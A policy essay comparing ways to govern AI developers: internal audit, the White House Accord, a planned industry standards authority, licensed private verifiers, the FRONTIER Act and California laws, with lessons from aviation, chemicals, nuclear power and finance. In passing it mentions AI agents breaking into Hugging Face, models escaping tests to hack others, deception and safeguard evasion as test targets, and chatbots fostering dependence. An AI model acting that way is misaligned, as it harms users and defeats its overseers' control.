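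Schuett makes the fullest case for internal audit but doesn't want companies to rely on it alone. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent in theory, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett therefore sees outside auditors as an important complement and expects regulation to be necessary eventually.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has mostly sided with the companies. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before release. On September 29 he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that he described as self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new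 name for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, so the Accord doesn't cover Copilot.

Each company promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed
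- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

This is close to the structure Schuett recommends, with an outside auditor added. The president's talk of self-policing therefore understates the document, which commits the companies to both internal and external checks. The commitment to external checks is also in tension with the Chamber coalition's claim that third-party audits generally don't advance safety. It doesn't strictly contradict that claim, because a company may welcome an auditor it picks itself and still oppose one that reports to an attorney general.

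Under a timeline the White House announced on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

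The Accord creates no legal duties, as Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* notes, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

For ordinary chatbot users, the bigger gap is the subject matter. The Accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for controls "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and for models that don't hack into other systems. "Areas like" could cover self-harm or emotional dependence, but a company could keep every promise in the Accord without testing how its chatbot treats a lonely 14-year-old.

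### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Critics of self-policing often bring up Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, has long let employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all. Boeing staff did a good deal of this work on the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the software responded to false readings, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator, that its employees had conflicts of interest when they acted on the regulator's behalf, and that the company was under pressure to compete with Airbus.

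The Boeing case is a difficulty even for the careful version of the argument for keeping safety governance inside firms. Boeing had a regulator with legal power over it, and the employees who did the certification work had formal duties to that regulator. In 1982, Braithwaite had cited aviation as an early, partial example of enforced self-regulation. American chatbot companies are currently under much less supervision than Boeing was.

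Defenders of internal governance can reply that insiders are necessary, even if they aren't sufficient, because the regulator could not have certified the aircraft without Boeing's engineers, who knew it best. Congress seems to have agreed. Its 2020 reform still let company employees do certification work, but gave the regulator more control over which employees do it and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

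I find that reply convincing, but it defends only a division of labour in which somebody outside the company can still overrule the company. It also depends on outsiders noticing when the insiders fail. Regulators could hardly miss that something was wrong with the MAX after two crashes in five months. If a chatbot harmed the same number of people in separate private conversations, the harm might go unnoticed for years.

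## A self-regulatory body founded by the largest developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to found a joint body that would write safety standards for the companies training the most capable models. Such a body could in principle overrule a developer that ignores its own safety team. But it would be checking the companies that founded it, and they would probably pay for it too.

### How the plan arose

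The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argued that intense commercial and geopolitical competition had let AI advance faster than anyone's understanding of it. He proposed an American standards body, modelled on the stockbrokers' self-regulator FINRA, that would work like this:

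- It would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Models below the threshold would be exempt.
- Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
- The body would test for hacking ability, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
- Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.
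- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running within months and said his talks with the Trump administration were going well, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the executives who praised the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a tougher option, a federal agency like the one for aviation that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

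The plan then lost its government component. The White House drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, links the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

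The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already talking by the time Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on September 12. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

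The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The group was considering several people for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached.

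The Authority does not seem to have launched. A news aggregator reported a launch in October, but better-sourced reports from late September gave a target of the end of the year or early 2027, and nothing in the founders' own writing supports the earlier date. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) reviewed events since September in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He mentioned Anthropic's outside evaluators and the White House Accord, but no new standards body. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. On December 4 he was backing a different set of voluntary principles, launched by King Charles. These are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

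The same companies already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023 to advance safety research, develop tests and collect good practices, according to Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also used it to share information about Chinese competitors that were copying their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This copying is a legitimate security concern as well as a commercial one. The Forum has shown that rivals can cooperate, but it doesn't punish members for unsafe products. The Authority's planners want a body with more power to enforce its standards.

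### How FINRA works, and how the plan compares

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Member fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. It also licenses brokers, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

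Much of FINRA's power comes from federal law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, so a firm can't simply keep selling them after FINRA expels it. FINRA examines every member at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. It can demand records and interview staff. In 2021 it fined Robinhood, a trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest, partly over misleading information and outages that locked people out of their accounts.

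The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later for frontier models | Undecided, with Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |
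| Money | Fees from members | Mostly from industry | No published details |
| Checks | Regular examinations of firms and their records | Tests of models before release | Support for outside testing and certification of auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US release without a pass | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |

Hassabis's original proposal resembled FINRA fairly closely, at least in its later, compulsory stage. The Authority keeps the industry's role in writing standards but so far lacks the features that force a brokerage firm to obey. The founders could add some of these by contract, though no such terms have emerged. For example, they could pay a deposit they would lose if they broke the rules, or give the Authority the right to publish failures without their consent.

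The body Hassabis proposed would also differ from FINRA in what it examines. A large part of FINRA's work concerns how firms treat ordinary customers. If a broker puts a pensioner's savings into a risky fund, an examiner can look at the account, the adviser's notes and the firm's instructions to its staff. An equivalent examiner for chatbots would check how a company handled a sample of conversations with distressed users. Hassabis instead proposed testing models for dangerous abilities before release. His plan would exempt a companion app running on an older model, however badly the company behind it treated users.

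### Speed, skill and a common standard

The best argument for the Authority is that the government currently has little capacity to do the job. The federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A body funded by the largest developers could hire more people, offer better salaries and buy the computing power that large tests need.

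The body could also change its tests faster than a legislature could. Hassabis suggested updating them perhaps every quarter, because a test becomes useless once every model passes it or developers have trained their models to do well on it. Developers would help write the first tests, but he wanted the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret from the companies.

Even an imperfect common standard would be valuable. Nobody can currently compare the self-harm scores in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. If both companies used the same simulated conversations and graders, parents and regulators could see which chatbot did better. Common rules might also reduce the pressure on a careful company to release a product early because its rivals will. Altman seems to have had this in mind when he said the industry should coordinate to "have enough time to do this safely", according to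 CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

Companies could learn from each other's accidents too. If memory in one chatbot turned out to reinforce users' delusions, other companies could read about it in an incident report before they launched a similar feature. Today they may hear about it from a lawsuit, perhaps a year later. Sharing reports would help even if the Authority couldn't fine anyone, although members would have to trust it with embarrassing information.

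A public agency with a bigger budget could also offer much of the money, knowledge and coordination these arguments rely on. The founders say they want such an agency. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in November Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third-party organisations they license. An Authority with no government role therefore looks more like a fallback than anyone's first choice.

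### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the three founders. In September he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objects to the labs writing the guardrails for AI, but doesn't deny that it needs them. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

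The worry is that large developers could use regulation to do what economists call raising rivals' costs. A $10 million testing bill means little to Google but could sink a small company, so Google might welcome the expense if everyone had to bear it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this argument to Amodei's request that governments make all frontier developers accept outside evaluators, as Anthropic has. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to the Baptists who campaigned for bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons and the bootleggers who profited from them. The article casts Amodei in both roles. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly argues that only established, wealthy companies could meet the new burdens.

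A standards body could shut out rivals without charging them anything. aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Suppose the founders required every developer to be able to withdraw an unsafe model within a day. Anthropic could do that with Claude, but an open-source developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The requirement might be sensible and still remove the cheapest competition.

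Hassabis anticipated some of this. He would exempt startup and university models that are below the frontier, though the body itself would decide where the frontier begins. He would also give open-source developers seats on the board. These protections would help small firms a good deal, but they would do less for a company like Meta, which is big enough to reach the frontier and isn't among the founders.

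The critics have interests too. Gomez would benefit from weaker incumbents, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed a draft order that would have applied to Meta and to companies that buy Nvidia's chips. None of the critics has measured how much a common test would cost a new entrant. The cartel objection is still a good reason to keep the founders from controlling the thresholds and to let excluded companies appeal to someone outside the body.

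Senator Bernie Sanders objects to the Authority because he thinks the danger calls for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". On his view it would be too weak, whereas Gomez worries that it would be too strong. Both could be right, since a private body might burden its founders' competitors while failing to restrain the founders.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She said they also need measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty on the company to fix what they find, and a clear division of responsibility. The Authority plans to write standards and reporting rules. A duty to fix problems would be harder to enforce,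 because a founder that disliked a finding could presumably ignore it or leave.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can still write technical standards together, and in many industries they do. They risk breaking the law when they use a standard to exclude a rival or agree to give customers less. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit had helped pack a standards meeting with people who would vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to shield the company from antitrust liability.

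Good motives may not help either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers make an uncomfortably similar argument when they call for an agreed slowdown.

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the case relies heavily on Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supporting Amodei's essay on September 12, the day it appeared. The plaintiffs trace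 the coordination to July, when leading labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that these public statements amounted to an agreement. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Antitrust law generally protects such requests.

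Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination on the pace of development would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

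They disagree less than it appears, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users looks fairly safe, particularly if any company can use it and each decides for itself what to do with the results. A promise to delay the next model by six months is much riskier, since customers would directly lose something they might have bought. A rule that nobody releases a model until it passes the test falls somewhere in between, and Hassabis's body might eventually do all three.

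Companies have had little official guidance on how far competitors may legally collaborate. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on the subject in December 2024. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by mid-year, according to aicentral. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from useful safety work. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that the law might prevent even a verified pause.

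FINRA has more protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the fixed commissions charged by New York Stock Exchange members, since Congress had given the SEC the job of supervising them. Dropping federal oversight therefore deprived the Authority of legal protection as well as power. If a supervisor approved its rules, it would have a stronger defence against lawsuits from subscribers and from competitors like Cohere.

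### A scheme for companion chatbots

The Authority would deal mainly with very large harms. The AI companion initiative of BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that runs self-regulatory programmes in advertising and privacy, is the industry scheme closest to consumer chatbots. The non-profit's older work with children gives some idea of what such a scheme can do.

Its Children's Advertising Review Unit, which dates from 1974, monitors advertising, apps and websites aimed at children. When it finds a breach of its guidelines, it asks the company to make changes and publishes the decision. The unit can't fine companies, but it can refer them to the Federal Trade Commission if they refuse to cooperate.

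The unit also runs a privacy programme that the Commission has approved under the federal children's privacy law. Companies that follow an approved programme's rules count as complying with the law, so they have a good reason to join. The Commission oversees the programmes. In 2021 Aristotle, which ran a competing programme, withdrew after Commission staff questioned whether it was monitoring its members properly.

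This model would suit some chatbot problems quite well. A reviewer could open an account as a 14-year-old and check whether the app asks for the user's age, claims to be human or begs the user not to log off. These checks don't require access to private conversations or the model's weights. But the reviewer would need the company's data to tell how often real teenagers become dependent on the app.

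A voluntary scheme for companion chatbots would also tend to attract companies with safety staff and a reputation to protect, while an app with no self-harm policy could stay out. The privacy programme deals with this partly by offering members a legal benefit, and non-members remain subject to the same law. A companion scheme would need a similar law to have much effect on the worst products.

### Chemicals, nuclear power and finance

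Other industries have tried policing themselves, with very different results. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's main trade association required its members to commit to codes on pollution, plant safety and communication with neighbours. In the early years, members largely assessed their own progress and faced no compulsory outside audits or serious penalties.

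King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used the federal inventory of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for plant size and type of production. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

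Companies report the inventory's figures themselves, so members may simply have reported more honestly. But in a later study using different statistical methods, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

In a companion study, the same two researchers found that Responsible Care substantially reduced industrial accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, the result fits Braithwaite's view that voluntary programmes mainly stop violations that already cost the company money. A voluntary programme for AI developers might therefore help prevent a model from breaking out of a test and hacking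 another company, which embarrasses everyone involved, but it probably wouldn't make a companion chatbot less engrossing.

The nuclear industry did much better. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every company operating a commercial reactor joined. INPO sends teams, including experienced staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant for a week or more and grade it. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' belief that one more bad accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

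INPO's reports are confidential, so it exerts pressure mostly within the industry. Chief executives heard the grades at a meeting of their peers, and poor grades could raise a utility's insurance costs. INPO could also bypass a chief executive and go to the utility's board. After the government closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987, partly because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO harshly criticized the utility's management in a written assessment, and the utility's top executives soon left.

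Safety indicators improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, which suggests they broke down less. The improvement can't all be attributed to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its rules over the same period and there was no comparison group of utilities outside INPO. Rees stresses that INPO's influence depended partly on the Commission, which could close a plant whose operators wouldn't cooperate.

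Evidence on FINRA is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public database to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA was therefore recording misconduct without removing many of the people responsible, though nobody knows how much more misconduct there would have been without it.

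FINRA also let some brokers remove allegations of misconduct from its database. In *Deleting Misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found that these brokers were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered Bernard Madoff's decades-long fraud, though both oversaw the firm he ran it through. Still, researchers could find the weaknesses in FINRA's system because so much of its data is public, while they could not do the same for INPO because its grades are confidential.

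### Which conditions the AI plan meets

The strongest programmes, INPO's and FINRA's, had inspectors who looked at what members did, substantial penalties, and a government regulator that could step in. Companies also couldn't avoid these programmes by refusing to join. Responsible Care initially lacked most of these features. Three industries are too few to prove which feature matters most, but the studies of the chemical industry fit the view that much of a programme's effect comes from its penalties.

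The AI plan would benefit from the small number of developers and the expertise of their engineers. A few developers make most of the popular chatbots, so a small team could get to know them all, and engineers could inspect each other's models much as INPO's reactor operators inspect each other's plants. Musk has similarly called on leading American and Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. But most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. OpenAI and Google compete for the same users, which makes it harder for them to open their systems to each other.

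Inspection, penalties and membership are all unsettled. The Authority might certify auditors without testing anything itself, and it has no known way to punish a founding developer. Meta probably won't take part at first, although it has signed the White House Accord and promised to hire an outside auditor. There is no government supervisor. The obvious candidate is the federal testing centre, but its budget is a tiny fraction of the SEC's, which is more than $2 billion. Former officials say the centre's staff have been asked to report informally to the White House, which worries critics who want the centre's findings kept free of politics.

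The developers do share one risk, because a disaster involving one model could bring harsh regulation for all of them, much as Three Mile Island did for the utilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI faced most of the criticism, but Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

That pressure is weaker for harm to individual users. When a teenager dies after confiding in a chatbot, the family sues the company that made it, and competitors can present their own products as safer. The companies still have some common interest in preventing such deaths, because any legislation that follows affects the whole industry. But for now the plan doesn't include tests for emotional dependence, and it gives the body no power over the companion apps that may be causing it.

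## Private verifiers licensed by government

In the fourth proposal, government decides what counts as safe enough and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet that standard. These organisations compete for developers' business. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes its own version to legislators and calls the private checkers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. By contrast, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has no government supervisor.

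Supporters think government is good at deciding which risks are acceptable but too slow to keep rewriting technical tests. Private verifiers could update their methods whenever the technology changed, and competition would give them a reason to improve.

### How the scheme works

Fathom's version has roughly these steps:

1. Government sets an outcome, such as a limit on some risk, without saying how to test for it.
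2. It licenses private verifiers that can show expertise and independence.
3. A developer that opts in chooses a verifier.
4. The verifier designs the tests and certifies the product if it passes.
5. The certified developer gets some protection from lawsuits.
6. If certified products turn out not to meet the outcome, the verifier can lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy the service, whereas Fathom relies on legal protection to attract them. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark would also let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer, which Fathom's proposal leaves out. Under Fathom's proposal, a verifier's main threat is to refuse certification and lose the client. This makes it hard to respond to a moderately serious problem, whereas a fine would let the verifier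 punish the developer and keep the contract.

Voluntary certification is a bigger problem with companion apps. A company with no self-harm policy has little reason to apply for a certificate it would fail, unless customers or courts start to expect one.

### A suicidal teenager as a test case

In *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots*, Fathom applies its scheme to chatbots. Verifiers would "crash test" them against safety outcomes that government has set, and keep monitoring them after certification. The paper doesn't spell out a full example.

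A state might require chatbots to withhold information about suicide methods from suicidal minors and direct them to help, in long conversations as well as short ones. No chatbot will do this every time, so the state also has to say how often it may fail. Legislators may be reluctant to set that limit, but if they don't, a private firm will decide how much failure is acceptable.

The verifier might then test the chatbot by opening accounts as simulated 15-year-olds and holding 3,000 conversations, some spread over weeks so that the chatbot's memory fills up. If it found no serious failures, a standard statistical rule implies that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. If more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, as OpenAI estimates, that could mean a thousand serious failures a week. The verifier would therefore need far more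 conversations, or access to the company's logs, to certify a very low rate. The estimate also assumes that simulated teenagers behave like real ones.

A certificate would have to cover a particular version of the product, and a major change should trigger a new check. The "adult mode" that OpenAI planned for ChatGPT and shelved in March 2026 would have been such a change. The system for checking users' ages reportedly had an error rate above 10%. OpenAI called the cancellation a business decision, and Fathom notes that no rule would stop the company from reversing it.

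Revoking a verifier's license is the hardest step. If three teenagers die after confiding in a certified chatbot, the verifier may have tested it badly, the company may have hidden something, or the failures may fall within the rate the state tolerated. With so few deaths, the government can't easily tell a careless verifier from an unlucky one. It would learn more by rerunning a sample of the verifier's tests every few months.

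Emotional dependence is harder still. Fathom suggests that a certified companion chatbot must not measurably increase dependence over time or displace real-world socialising. It concedes that there is no agreed way to measure these effects, but argues, perhaps rightly, that setting the outcome would push verifiers to develop one. Fathom cites a four-week MIT trial in which heavy daily users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness could have driven some of the use. If two verifiers measured dependence differently and reached opposite conclusions, the government would have no good way to tell which should lose its licence.

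This is a serious weakness because the scheme relies on government being able to judge verifiers by results. Where results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer recommended regulating how companies manage risk. For now, licensed verifiers therefore look better suited to checking crisis referrals than dependence.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill based on this idea is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with several colleagues from both parties. Unlike Fathom's general scheme, it would require verification, but only for developers that in the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion would need an annual audit of whether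 they follow their own safety frameworks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the verifiers. Applicants would submit their proposed tests and their staff's qualifications, and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether that is enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

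A verifier loses its licence if the models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. But it can keep the licence if it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This exception is good because it gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing.

The bill is weaker on consequences for developers. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million a day from a developer that refuses access or fails to respond to a report. Rejecting a verifier's recommendation isn't itself a listed violation, though later regulations might make some fixes compulsory. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or up to 90 days, renewable, on a final one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*,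 2026). Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill's standard is also vague, treating risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Deciding how many deaths a cure for some disease would justify is a political question, which regulatory markets are supposed to leave to government. Under the bill, verifiers would answer much of that question through the methods they propose, subject to the Under Secretary's approval.

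The bill would change little for consumer chatbots. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, so separate suicides wouldn't count even if there were more than 50. The bill would override state rules on auditing for catastrophic risk but not laws protecting minors, so the audits in California's Adam's Law would probably remain in force.

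OpenAI backs the bill's requirement for independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says both large developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing.

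The bill was still waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress starts in January will lapse. Trahan will then be in the majority and could reintroduce the bill, perhaps with different terms.

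### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI checkers on September 9, 2026. SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), along with procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has the right expertise and can handle conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

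Earlier in the summer, SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for products that go well beyond it. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on August 24, so the bill provides for official verifiers but does not define the outcome they should verify. Working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help identify standards.

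The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called the framework premature. It said legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine. This criticism of the final text is fair, although the industry had also welcomed the removal of standards that would have settled some of this.

The second law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit the law covers without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer it to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, according to the legislative summaries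 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A chatbot company could use both laws to show parents that a qualified outsider had checked its product. SB 813 isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so a verifier could specialise in crisis conversations. But as long as verification is voluntary and has no set standard, a certificate will be only as reliable as the verifier's own methods.

### Should government do the testing itself?

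In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory third-party tests for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei left open whether the tests should be done by a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or by private organisations that government authorises and inspects.

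This goes further than the FRONTIER Act, which requires no routine approval before release and lets the Commerce Secretary intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism. Under either plan, a chatbot could pass every test and still handle suicidal users badly.

Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), evaluators would review a developer's latest risk report and say publicly whether they disagreed with it. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

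A public tester is attractive because it has no clients to lose. Scholl expects private verifiers to do the minimum that government requires while competing on speed and cost, much as credit-rating agencies competed for banks' business before 2008. A public agency could also share what it learned from one company's failures with inspectors at other companies.

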